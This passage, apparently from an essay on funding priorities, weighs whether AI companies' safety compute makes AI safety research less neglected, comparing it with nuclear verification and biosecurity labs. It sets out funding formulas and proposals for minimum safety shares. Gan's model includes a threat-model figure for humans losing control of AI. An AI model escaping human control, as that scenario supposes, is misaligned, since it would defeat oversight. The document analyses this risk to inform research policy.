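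A better counterexample is the biosecurity work that AI companies do. Epoch AI found that 95 percent of frontier language models have safeguards against biological misuse, compared with 1.4 percent of the other biological models, and nearly all of the protected frontier models filter requests or answers as they run. These filters use the company's chips, and only the company can install them on its service. The same is true of testing whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon. For this work, access to a company's compute and models matters in the same way as it does in AI safety. The work could reasonably go in either field's total, but an analyst who puts it in both will count the same GPU-hours twice.

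### What nuclear risk work is short of

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites around the world to check that countries are not diverting declared nuclear material to weapons. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allots €171.4 million (roughly $200 million) to verification in 2026, or 39 percent of the agency's operating budget. This verification budget is less than the estimated cost of Anthropic's safety compute over six months.

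Inspectors can do their job only if governments let them in. In mid-2025 the IAEA warned that Iran had accumulated over 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, the material closest to what a bomb needs. Attacks that June damaged several Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran refused access to them afterwards. The IAEA (2026) told its board in March that it had not had access to Iran's declared stocks of enriched uranium for more than eight months. By June it was reporting that it had stopped all field verification in Iran in February. The IAEA could still learn something about the sites from satellite images and computer analysis, but it could not use either to confirm how much uranium was there.

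Nuclear inspection is short of money as well as permission. The agency's members agreed to keep its 2026 budget at the 2025 level, without an increase for inflation, although demand for its work was rising. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* puts members' unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what they owed for 2025. The European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026) repeats a warning from the agency's head that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. The unpaid contributions equal nearly three-quarters of a year's spending on verification. If members paid, the agency could do more in countries that admit its inspectors, but not in those that refuse.

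Governments and a few companies they license control fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that makes a bomb possible. A charity can pay for better locks or for research on reactors that run on less-enriched fuel, but it can't buy a country's stockpile and dilute it.

People who work on preventing nuclear war, rather than the spread of weapons, depend on other things that governments control. An analyst without a security clearance can't see targeting plans or the procedures for confirming an attack, and so has to guess how likely a false alarm is to lead to a launch. Someone with a good proposal for changing those procedures needs the few officials who could adopt it to listen. Retired generals and former ministers are useful to nuclear charities largely because officials will listen to them, but the charities' accounts show only the salaries paid for this access.

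Some independent nuclear research uses a lot of compute. Scientists who study how smoke from burning cities would affect harvests run large climate models, but they can do this on ordinary research supercomputers without permission from a weapons laboratory.

### Supercomputers for nuclear weapons

The US nuclear weapons programme is the most obvious problem for the claim that compute is special to AI. In January 2025 the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory dedicated El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer, to managing the nuclear stockpile and to other national security research. It cost $600 million, according to Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) ranks it second in November 2026 and reports that it draws 29.7 megawatts.

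El Capitan belongs to a larger programme called Advanced Simulation and Computing, which also writes and maintains the software that simulates how warheads behave. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows $866 million for the programme in 2026 and a request for $910 million in 2027. Much of this must pay for people and software, because El Capitan's purchase price spread over five years is only $120 million a year.

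There is a serious argument that this work reduces risk. The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992 and three years later launched a programme to keep its warheads safe and reliable without them. NNSA, the agency in charge of the warheads, traces El Capitan to that decision. If the laboratories could no longer vouch for the weapons by simulation, a president might feel pressure to resume testing, and Russia and China might well follow. Simulations also help engineers make sure a warhead doesn't explode in a fire or a plane crash.

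But the same computers help the United States to build new weapons. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) lists modernisation among El Capitan's tasks and names two warheads under development, the W87-1 and the W93. The budget request also groups some existing projects into a $499 million programme for designing and prototyping advanced systems. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* reports that the programme's mission includes "accelerating the delivery of new nuclear capabilities". The Department of Energy says that the simulation programme also supports nonproliferation, emergency response and nuclear forensics (tracing nuclear material to its source), but it mentions this in one sentence, after a longer account of certifying and maintaining weapons.

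Under the purpose rule, most of this compute counts as maintaining and developing weapons. A fair comparison would treat it much like capabilities compute at an AI company, which may also make the product safer in some respects.

Whether to count simulation spending affects an estimate of neglectedness, though less than the size of the machines suggests. The government requested $2.39 billion for nuclear nonproliferation and counterterrorism in 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. Adding all $910 million of simulation would raise that total by 38 percent and, under the 1/R rule, lower the value of the next dollar by 28 percent. If only a tenth of the simulation work reduces risk, the total rises by about 4 percent. The smaller increase is more accurate unless simulation is what keeps countries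 from testing. In that case simulation would be worth far more than it costs, but a donor still couldn't add to the work.

El Capitan is also smaller than the big AI clusters. It has over 44,000 processors, according to ScienceBlog's *El Capitan supercomputer dominates three global rankings*, and each is, on paper, roughly equal to an H100 for AI work. That makes it slightly smaller than the 51,000 H100-equivalents in the example of one company's safety compute. ITPro gives the two largest AI sites a combined 2.12 million H100-equivalents, or nearly fifty El Capitans. This comparison leaves out the high-precision physics that El Capitan was built for and that AI chips do badly. Still, a company could give safety a small percentage of its chips and provide more capacity for AI work than the US government's best weapons computer.

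The weapons laboratories undermine one part of the argument that AI is unique. They build the dangerous thing, own the computers that simulate it and keep the software and data secret, much like an AI company with an unreleased model. However, most people who work to reduce nuclear risk don't need those computers. An inspector can measure uranium, and a diplomat can negotiate limits on missiles, without a warhead simulation. Some researchers probably do need the laboratories' help, such as those designing a way to confirm that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. Such exceptions are a larger part of AI safety, since many of its researchers want to examine the newest models directly.

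### Laboratories and inspection rights compared with chips

A sceptic could accept all this and still object that every field depends on something scarce that others control and that grant totals omit, and that compute is just AI safety's version. The table compares the main inputs to test this objection.

| Input | Who controls it | Can a donor buy more of it? | Does its cost appear in spending totals? |
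|---|---|---|---|
| Chips used by company safety teams | AI companies and their cloud providers | Yes, by renting similar chips | Rarely |
| Access to unreleased models | AI companies | No | No, it has no price |
| BSL-4 laboratories | Mostly governments | Only with official consent, over years | In government budgets, not in grant totals |
| Inspection rights | The countries under inspection | No | Only the inspectors' costs |
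| Weapons supercomputers | Nuclear-armed governments | No | Yes, in the published US budget |

BSL-4 laboratories closely resemble AI chips as a research resource. They are scarce, someone else decides who uses them, and lists of philanthropic grants don't include them. They can also add to the risk they exist to reduce. Global BioLabs reports that about three-quarters of operating BSL-4 laboratories are in cities, where an accidental release could be especially harmful. An analyst who counts company compute among AI safety's resources should therefore count the cost of running these laboratories among biosecurity's, at least for the time they spend on preventing pandemics.

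An AI company can move its safety team's chips to a commercial job within hours, and it loses income for as long as it doesn't. A government laboratory also has to choose between projects, but it has no comparable business that could use the same facilities. Its work on dangerous pathogens might lose out to other public health research, but that competition is much milder than the competition between safety research and the next model.

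Chips can also do some of the researchers' work by running AI agents. A BSL-4 laboratory makes certain experiments possible, but trained people still have to run them. Extra laboratories therefore make virologists more valuable, whereas extra chips may eventually replace some safety researchers. AI agents can read papers and design experiments for virologists too, but on current evidence the testing still requires a laboratory.

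An inspection right is more like model access than like chips, because using it doesn't use it up. An inspector who visits a uranium store on Monday can still visit on Tuesday, while an hour of chip time is gone once someone has used it. Permission can also end overnight without any change in the budget, as it did in Iran. In principle, METR could lose its access to Anthropic's systems the same way, because that access depends on the company's agreement. The IAEA at least has treaties that oblige countries to cooperate.

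In the 80,000 Hours framework, permissions like these fit better under solvability, meaning how far extra resources go, and shouldn't be counted as resources. Another €10 million might pay for many more inspections in Iran if inspectors have access to its sites, but it would do almost nothing for that part of the problem if they don't. Losing access lowers the value of a donor's next euro without making the field any less neglected.

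The sceptic is therefore right that AI safety isn't the only field that lacks an input it needs. But in AI, the same few companies create the risk, control the models that researchers most need to study, and direct a fast-growing supply of chips that can run both experiments and AI systems that do research. Neither biosecurity nor nuclear work combines all three.

### Comparing the fields in dollars

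Comparing fields only in dollars can overstate or understate how neglected one is relative to another. The 2025 tally of AI safety funding was $189 million, close to the IAEA's roughly $200 million for verification. Neither total is wrong for its own purpose, but they can't be used to rank the fields or to show that they are about equally neglected. The AI safety tally includes hardly any of the compute that AI companies give their safety teams, and the IAEA's figure covers only one organisation in a field where governments spend billions.

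Correcting only the AI side causes a different error. Suppose that analysts record $200 million a year for AI safety and $200 million for biosecurity. They then discover that company compute is worth another $300 million to AI safety researchers and government laboratories another $150 million to biosecurity researchers. If the two problems are otherwise alike, the 1/R rule gives these results:

| What the totals include | AI safety | Biosecurity | Value of the next AI safety dollar, relative to biosecurity |
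|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and salaries only | $200 million | $200 million | 1.0 |
| Company compute added | $500 million | $200 million | 0.4 |
| Compute and laboratories added | $500 million | $350 million | 0.7 |

An analyst who knows AI well but not laboratories would stop at the second row and direct too much money to biosecurity. The last row still relies on the assumption that a dollar of laboratory time adds as much to biosecurity as a dollar of chips adds to AI safety, which nobody has shown.

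Spending is also better documented in nuclear work and biosecurity than in AI safety. The simulation programme for US warheads has a line in a public budget, so readers who disagree about whether it reduces risk can include it in the total or leave it out. Many governments publish what their public health laboratories cost. The total for company safety compute is an estimate that could be several times too high or too low. Comparisons between AI safety and nuclear risk are therefore uncertain mostly because people disagree about what counts as nuclear risk reduction and because data on AI safety compute is missing.

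The correction for compute also goes out of date faster than the one for laboratories. The number of BSL-4 laboratories in operation, under construction or planned rose by about 17 percent in two years, while OpenAI's computing fleet grew more than sixteenfold between 2023 and 2025. An adviser could still use a 2023 figure for laboratories with a small adjustment, but a 2023 figure for the compute companies use for safety would now be too low by a factor of ten or more, unless safety's share had fallen sharply.

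## Whether company compute makes AI safety less neglected

An adviser who has put a dollar value on company safety compute still has to decide how much of it to add to the field's total. Suppose AI safety has $200 million a year from other sources and companies give their safety teams $600 million worth of compute, the amount in the earlier example of a company that spends $10 billion a year on R&D compute. Counting all of it makes the field four times as large and, under the 1/R rule, cuts the value of a donor's next dollar to a quarter of what it would be if none were counted. Most writers on neglectedness have counted all of it or none, usually without mentioning compute, but there is a good case for counting part of it.

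### Three ways to count it

The argument for counting company compute in full is that research uses up opportunities no matter who pays for it. If a company finds a reliable way to detect lying in its models and publishes it, a donor can no longer fund that discovery. 80,000 Hours is close to this position because it counts all direct effort on a problem, and so is Coefficient Giving, whose current definition of neglectedness includes what businesses do.

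GiveWell's 2013 wording covered only philanthropic funding and presence, so it would leave out company compute. *Is AI safety still neglected*, a forum answer, comes close to the same position by counting only people. It estimates that fewer than 50 people do promising work on existential AI safety and fewer than 200 work on AI safety full time, well below more recent counts. The best argument for this approach is that the field lacks people trying to solve the problem the donor cares about, and a large chip budget for people with other aims doesn't add any. A practical argument is that grant totals are fairly accurate, while estimates of company safety compute could be several times too high or too low, so adding the two makes the total less reliable. But leaving compute out is the same as estimating it at zero, which is certainly wrong.

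The same forum answer makes another point that doesn't depend on how compute is counted. If AI safety is ten times as large a problem as biological risk and returns are logarithmic, it should get ten times the resources, so it can be less neglected than other causes and still deserve more money. A participant in the 2023 discussion *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected* estimates that, for someone who thinks AI safety is a hundred times as important and tractable as preventing an existential biological catastrophe, it would remain the most neglected problem relative to its importance until it received at least $10 billion a year. This assumes that spending on biological risk stays about level, which the participant thinks is probably wrong. On this view, $600 million of compute lowers the value of the next dollar spent on AI safety but doesn't make AI safety a worse choice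 than biosecurity. People who think the two problems are about equally important would reach the opposite conclusion.

The third position is to count company compute at a discount. Its weight would be the number of dollars of ordinary safety funding that would use up as many of a donor's opportunities as one dollar of company compute. No published estimate of neglectedness appears to give company compute an explicit weight, but the idea of adjusting for impact isn't new. In its 2017 count of AI safety funding, the Centre for Effective Altruism noted that an impact-adjusted measure might matter more than the raw total.

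### The effect of a weight

If other resources are R, company compute is C and the weight is w, the effective total is R + wC. Under logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar, compared with its value when the analyst ignores company compute, is

R / (R + wC).

If R is $200 million and C is $600 million, a weight of one tenth gives 200/260, or about 77 percent. The table also shows the effect if benefits grow with the square root of resources, an assumption that may suit a young field better.

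| Weight | Effective total | Value of the next dollar, logarithmic returns | Value of the next dollar, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 million | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | $230 million | 87% | 93% |
| 0.1 | $260 million | 77% | 88% |
| 0.2 | $320 million | 63% | 79% |
| 0.5 | $500 million | 40% | 63% |
| 1 | $800 million | 25% | 50% |

If returns are logarithmic, raising the weight on company compute from 0 to 0.2 lowers the value of the next dollar by as much as raising it from 0.2 to 1. So even an adviser who is sure the weight is low can't ignore the compute, and it matters a good deal whether the weight is 0.05 or 0.2.

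### Reasons for a discount

A company's commercial motive for doing safety research may be a reason to give the company less credit, but not to think the field is more neglected. Sceptics of this research often argue that companies would do it anyway because it helps them sell models. But donors should avoid paying for work that will happen without them, so research that a company is certain to do belongs in the total. The sceptics may mean that the work is really product development, and some of it surely is. But the 6 percent share behind the $600 million already excludes work that serves safety and capabilities equally, so a discount for commercial motives could remove the same compute twice.

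Donors also can't direct company compute, which justifies discounting it somewhat but not excluding it. Coefficient Giving counts government spending on tuberculosis, which donors can't direct either. But a donor who controlled the $600 million would spend it differently. They might put a third of it into salaries, or move chips from a team with too many to a team with too few. Because nobody balances company compute against the field's other spending, its last dollar may do much less good than the last dollar of a grant.

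Donors don't control companies but may be able to influence them. Suppose a $1 million policy campaign raises by 1 percentage point the chance that companies will add $600 million of safety compute for a year. The campaign would produce $6 million of compute on average, which is worth $1.2 million at a weight of 0.2. The 1 percentage point figure is invented, and a campaign could easily achieve less.

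Secrecy is a stronger reason to discount company compute. If a company solves a problem and keeps the solution to itself, other companies' models are no safer, and an outside group may spend a donor's money solving the problem again. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

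The redacted evidence concerned the speed of AI development, so it doesn't show that Anthropic hides its safety results. Companies have published a lot of their safety research, including the code for Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers and Google DeepMind's autoencoders. Private results are also useful inside the company, which may be where the most dangerous models are. If a company publishes a fraction p of its results, and each private result does v times as much good as a published one, secrecy reduces the value of its research to

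p + (1 − p)v.

If the company publishes half its results and each private result is worth 40 percent as much as a published one, its average result is worth 0.7 of a published one. Even if the company published nothing, the average would be 0.4.

Companies may also break their promises, as the outcome of OpenAI's 2023 pledge suggests, but this affects the amount of compute and not the weight. An analyst should count the compute that safety teams have used or can expect to get, not what a company has merely announced. Commitments can change even at companies known for caution. Mowshowitz discusses a charge by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A donor making a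 three-year grant should therefore allow for the possibility that a company's safety compute will fall.

Under the 1/R rule, uncertainty about company compute makes outside money more valuable on average than a single best guess suggests. Suppose companies are equally likely to keep supplying $600 million of compute or to supply none. If that compute is counted at full weight, the next dollar is worth 25 percent of its original value in the first case and 100 percent in the second, for an average of 62.5 percent. Using the average compute of $300 million in the formula instead gives 40 percent, which is much too low.

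### Whether companies work on the hardest problems

The most important reason for a discount is that companies may work on different problems from the ones donors want to solve. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks very good to someone who believes the problems are difficult but solvable with its current approaches. If the problems are well beyond those approaches, he thinks things look grim for everyone. In that case, another thousand GPU-hours spent on the same approaches would take up few of the opportunities a donor should care about.

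Suppose the $200 million is split evenly between two equally important sets of problems, one that companies also study and one that they don't. Company compute raises spending on the first set from $100 million to $700 million, so the next dollar there is worth one-seventh of what it was. The next dollar for the second set is worth as much as before, so a donor who funds only that set still gets the full value. Splitting a donation evenly between the sets gives an average of 57 percent of the original value per dollar, the same as if company compute were given a weight of 0.25 across the whole field.

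That calculation is a reason to estimate neglectedness separately for each kind of work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 489 people at 45 organisations working on policy, governance and advocacy. GPU-hours spent on interpretability can replace almost none of their work, so a donor who funds it should give company compute a weight close to zero. A donor who pays outside groups to train sparse autoencoders on open models should give it a much higher weight, because Google DeepMind has already trained and released thousands of them.

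Even in the areas where companies work, a lot of research remains. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as believing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. His statement is consistent with logarithmic returns, under which a field never runs out of useful work but each further gain takes more effort. It is also a reason not to be too confident about which problems are the hardest. A donor who thinks company researchers are wasting their time on alignment could be wrong, and should count at least part of the researchers' effort.

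### When more compute makes researchers more valuable

Giving company compute a positive weight always lowers the estimated value of the next dollar. But if chips and researchers are complements, extra chips make a safety team's next researcher more valuable, so the right weight for a donor who pays for that researcher would be negative.

Company compute can strengthen the case for some grants, which is the best reply to anyone who wants to count it in full against every kind of grant. If a company safety team has plenty of chips but too few people, the company's compute is a reason to fund a fellowship that trains people who then join the team. A similar argument applies to an outside group with a company's permission to run experiments on its models. It doesn't apply to a group with no access, unless the company releases tools that the group can use.

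The effect may not last. As AI agents take over more of the research, extra compute starts to replace researchers instead of sitting idle until they can use it, and the weight for this kind of grant becomes positive again. The effect could reverse sooner if the company lets the fellow work on its next product.

### Which weights the evidence can support

An analyst can build a weight for technical research from three factors, each between 0 and 1: how much the chips are worth to safety researchers relative to what they cost the company, how much is lost to secrecy, and how far the research overlaps with work that donors would otherwise fund. The table gives a low, middle and high guess for each.

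| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the chips to researchers, relative to cost | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Value left after secrecy | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Overlap with what donors fund | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Weight (the three multiplied together) | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Value of the next dollar | 87% | 61% | 40% |

These figures are guesses. The middle figure in the first row comes from the earlier invented example, in which outside groups would pay $360 million for compute that cost $600 million. Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent, but companies may be most secretive about the research that donors would like to fund.

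For technical research, the evidence rules out a weight of 0, because outside researchers already use methods, code and autoencoders that came from company compute. It also rules out a weight of 1, which would require chips to be as useful as cash, no loss from secrecy and complete overlap with donors' priorities. Anything from 0.05 to 0.5 is defensible, and 0.2 is a reasonable working figure. The 0.1 used in the earlier calculation is somewhat sceptical. An adviser could narrow the range by asking grantees how often they have dropped or changed a project because a company had already done the work.

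The amount of compute now matters at least as much as the weight given to it. The earlier estimate of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined safety compute in 2026 was about $1 billion to $2.2 billion. At a weight of 0.2, this adds $200 million to $440 million to the field's resources. If other resources are still $200 million, the next dollar is worth 31 to 50 percent of its value in an estimate that leaves out compute. If they have grown to $400 million, it is worth 48 to 67 percent. So even when steeply discounted, company compute probably makes technical AI safety research considerably less neglected than one would conclude from grant totals, though the effect is far smaller than if compute were counted at its full dollar value.

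### The amount of safety compute and its share

The discussion so far uses the absolute amount of safety compute, but public debate is more often about its share, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a company has 100 units of R&D compute and gives safety 6. A year later it has 400 units and gives safety 16. Safety compute has grown 2.7-fold, but its share has fallen from 6 to 4 percent, while capabilities compute has grown about fourfold, from 94 units to 384. Someone worried about the company's priorities would be right to say that safety had lost ground, even though someone deciding where to give money would also be right that more safety research was under way.

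*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a meeting that Singapore organised to encourage public and private investment in safety research, so that the research keeps pace with advancing capabilities. That goal concerns the relative measure, since an increase in safety compute doesn't meet it if capabilities compute rises faster.

It is tempting to conclude that safety research becomes more neglected whenever its share falls, but this doesn't follow. Suppose the benefits B depend on safety resources R relative to capabilities resources N, with logarithmic returns:

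B = a log(R/N) = a log R − a log N.

If N quadruples, B falls and the world is worse off, but the value of the next safety dollar, the derivative of B with respect to R, is still a/R. With square-root returns, where B = a√(R/N), quadrupling N halves the value of the next dollar, because a dollar now buys a smaller increase in R/N.

Faster capabilities growth can still make safety funding more valuable by raising the amount at stake. If more capable models could do more damage, preventing a given fraction of that damage does more good. In the 80,000 Hours framework, this raises the problem's scale, not its neglectedness. An adviser who uses safety's low share of company compute to raise both the scale and neglectedness scores counts the same fact twice.

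Share of compute also may not reflect differences in output. ETV Bharat reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year before. If AI had made the company's safety research only 1.5 times as fast, safety would have fallen behind without any change in its share of compute.

### Proposals for a minimum share

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors argued that at least one-third of AI R&D budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, discusses this call alongside OpenAI's pledge. A third is more than five times the 6 percent of R&D compute that Anthropic reported for one week in July 2026. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since a budget includes salaries as well as chips and "ethical use" could cover work that Anthropic didn't count. For a company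 that spends $10 billion on R&D compute, a third would be $3.3 billion. Counting that amount at a weight of 0.1, alongside $200 million of other resources, would reduce the value of a donor's next dollar to about 38 percent of what it would be if the compute were left out.

According to Gan, AI Futures Project has proposed that companies devote minimum shares of their compute to customers and to transparent safety research, with a monthly limit on risk. The minimum for transparent safety research would increase the compute spent on safety, and that compute would do more to make the field less neglected because outsiders could use the results. Unlike under OpenAI's pledge, the amount required would also grow as the company added compute, because the minimum is a share of current compute.

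Other proposals from 2026 would take compute away from capabilities without reserving a set share for safety. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities work falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute, and customers get 51 percent. The remaining 29 percent includes misuse classifiers and idle chips as well as any safety research. Such a slowdown would reduce the risk by allowing more time, but most of the compute it frees would not go to safety research.

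In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose waiting for evidence of danger. Governments would specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and a company that crossed one would get incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They don't say what share of its resources the company should move, and they aren't certain that the benefits of slowing AI development outweigh the drawbacks. Their approach suits people who doubt that the danger is close, but it would let companies choose how much compute to use for safety until they cross a threshold.

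### A model of safety's share

Gan, an economist, models how a company should divide its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In his baseline, capabilities research gets 50 percent, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. At that split, it takes 18 months to advance from a model that can automate coding to one that outperforms the best human experts, with a 75 percent chance that people lose control of AI along the way. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments taken from AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan stresses that his results show what those judgments imply and are not estimates of the real risk.

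Safety research in the model builds up knowledge that reduces later danger. The speed of learning, compared with its speed at the baseline share, is

y = ½ + ½√(s/0.05),

where s is safety's share of all compute. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company learns something by studying the models it has already released. The rest has diminishing returns. Doubling safety's share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

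The formula gives a modest gain from the proposed increase in safety's share to a third of research compute. Safety and capabilities research together use 55 percent of the company's compute in the baseline, so safety would get about 18 percent of the total. That is 3.7 times as much compute as before, and safety researchers would learn about 1.5 times as fast. Capabilities research would drop from 50 to about 37 percent of compute, which in Gan's model slows its pace by about 14 percent at a given date and level of capability. The gain from this slowdown adds to the gain from faster learning.

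These results depend on Gan's assumption that learning responds to safety's share of compute rather than the amount. The assumption has some support, since interpretability and testing take more compute as models grow. But his scenario also has total compute doubling every six months, so a constant 5 percent share is eight times as much compute after 18 months. If learning responded to the amount in the same way, it would be 1.9 times as fast by then even with the share unchanged. A minimum share matters much more if Gan's assumption is right, and there is no good measurement that would settle whether it is.

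### Objections to a fixed share

Safety research may not need a third of the compute. Infobae reported Anthropic's caveat that it usually needs less than training very large models. Forcing a company to supply more chips than its safety researchers can use would raise the share without producing much research. AI agents could use some of the extra. Constantin reports that by mid-August 2026, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by usage each used more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day at customer prices. A safety team of 100 people working at that rate for 250 days would use about $175 million worth a year. If the team were allocated $600 million worth of compute, it would still need experiments that could use the other $425 million.

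The growth of company compute makes this problem worse. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, a safety team with a fixed share of it will have 16 times as much after two years, and few teams could grow that fast. Company compute may not keep growing this quickly, because OpenAI already used an estimated 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. As the leading companies use more of the world's compute, their growth will depend more on how fast manufacturers can make chips.

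A constant share is probably also the wrong schedule. Gan compares rules that reduce service to customers by the same amount. In his scenario, raising safety's share of compute to a constant 14.8 percent, with the increase taken entirely from customers, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. The best schedule he found with the same reduction in service starts with more than a third of all compute in safety and falls to 5 percent halfway through the development of capabilities. It lowers the chance to 51 percent, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. A law could set a high share that declines over time, but companies would have to supply the most compute when they have the fewest safety staff to use it.

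A target also gives companies a reason to relabel their work. Dean and Larsen worry that companies could do this without lying, by misclassifying capabilities research or using outside compute, and they recommend that companies explicitly state that they are doing neither. As an example of the second, suppose a company with 100 units of R&D compute gives 6 to safety and moves 40 units of capabilities research to a partner's data centre. If its report leaves out those 40 units, its reported safety share rises from 6 to 10 percent.

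Stricter definitions can also restrict safety work. Westover and Sheffield normally exempt some safety work from their definition of capabilities activities, but they suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety activities if the line proves too hard to enforce. A cap on capabilities compute would then limit those activities too. A regulator who wanted both a cap on capabilities and a minimum for safety would need a definition that stayed reliable under the pressures created by both rules.

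Choosing a fixed safety share in advance can be harder when safety work also improves capabilities. Gan tests fixed rules on 13 sets of assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten where safety compute doesn't advance capabilities, committing to a fixed share before knowing which set is true raises the chance of catastrophe by less than 0.3 percentage points, compared with the best fixed share chosen with that knowledge. In the other three, the increase can reach 5.9 points in his main case, because safety work brings better models sooner. Customers then lose less than the regulator expected, so it could have required a higher safety share.

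Competition discourages companies from committing a high share of their compute to safety on their own. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that industry insiders think the race between companies and countries may be incompatible with safety. Amodei, in a reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reprints, argues that a company does much more to raise the industry's standards if it is at the frontier. By this reasoning, a company that gave up a third of its research compute while its rivals gave up nothing would lose influence as well as sales. Fist and colleagues say policies should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries. A legal minimum for every American developer would avoid the problem within the United States but not between countries.

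A minimum share also doesn't specify where the compute comes from. If it comes from customers, capabilities advance on schedule and the company loses revenue. If it comes from capabilities research, safety researchers have more time before each new level of capability, but customers wait longer for better models. Gan finds that the better source depends partly on how much compute already goes to research. Above about 64 percent, taking the next unit from capabilities research reduces more risk for each unit of service that customers lose. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the share that went to research could be above or below 64 percent.
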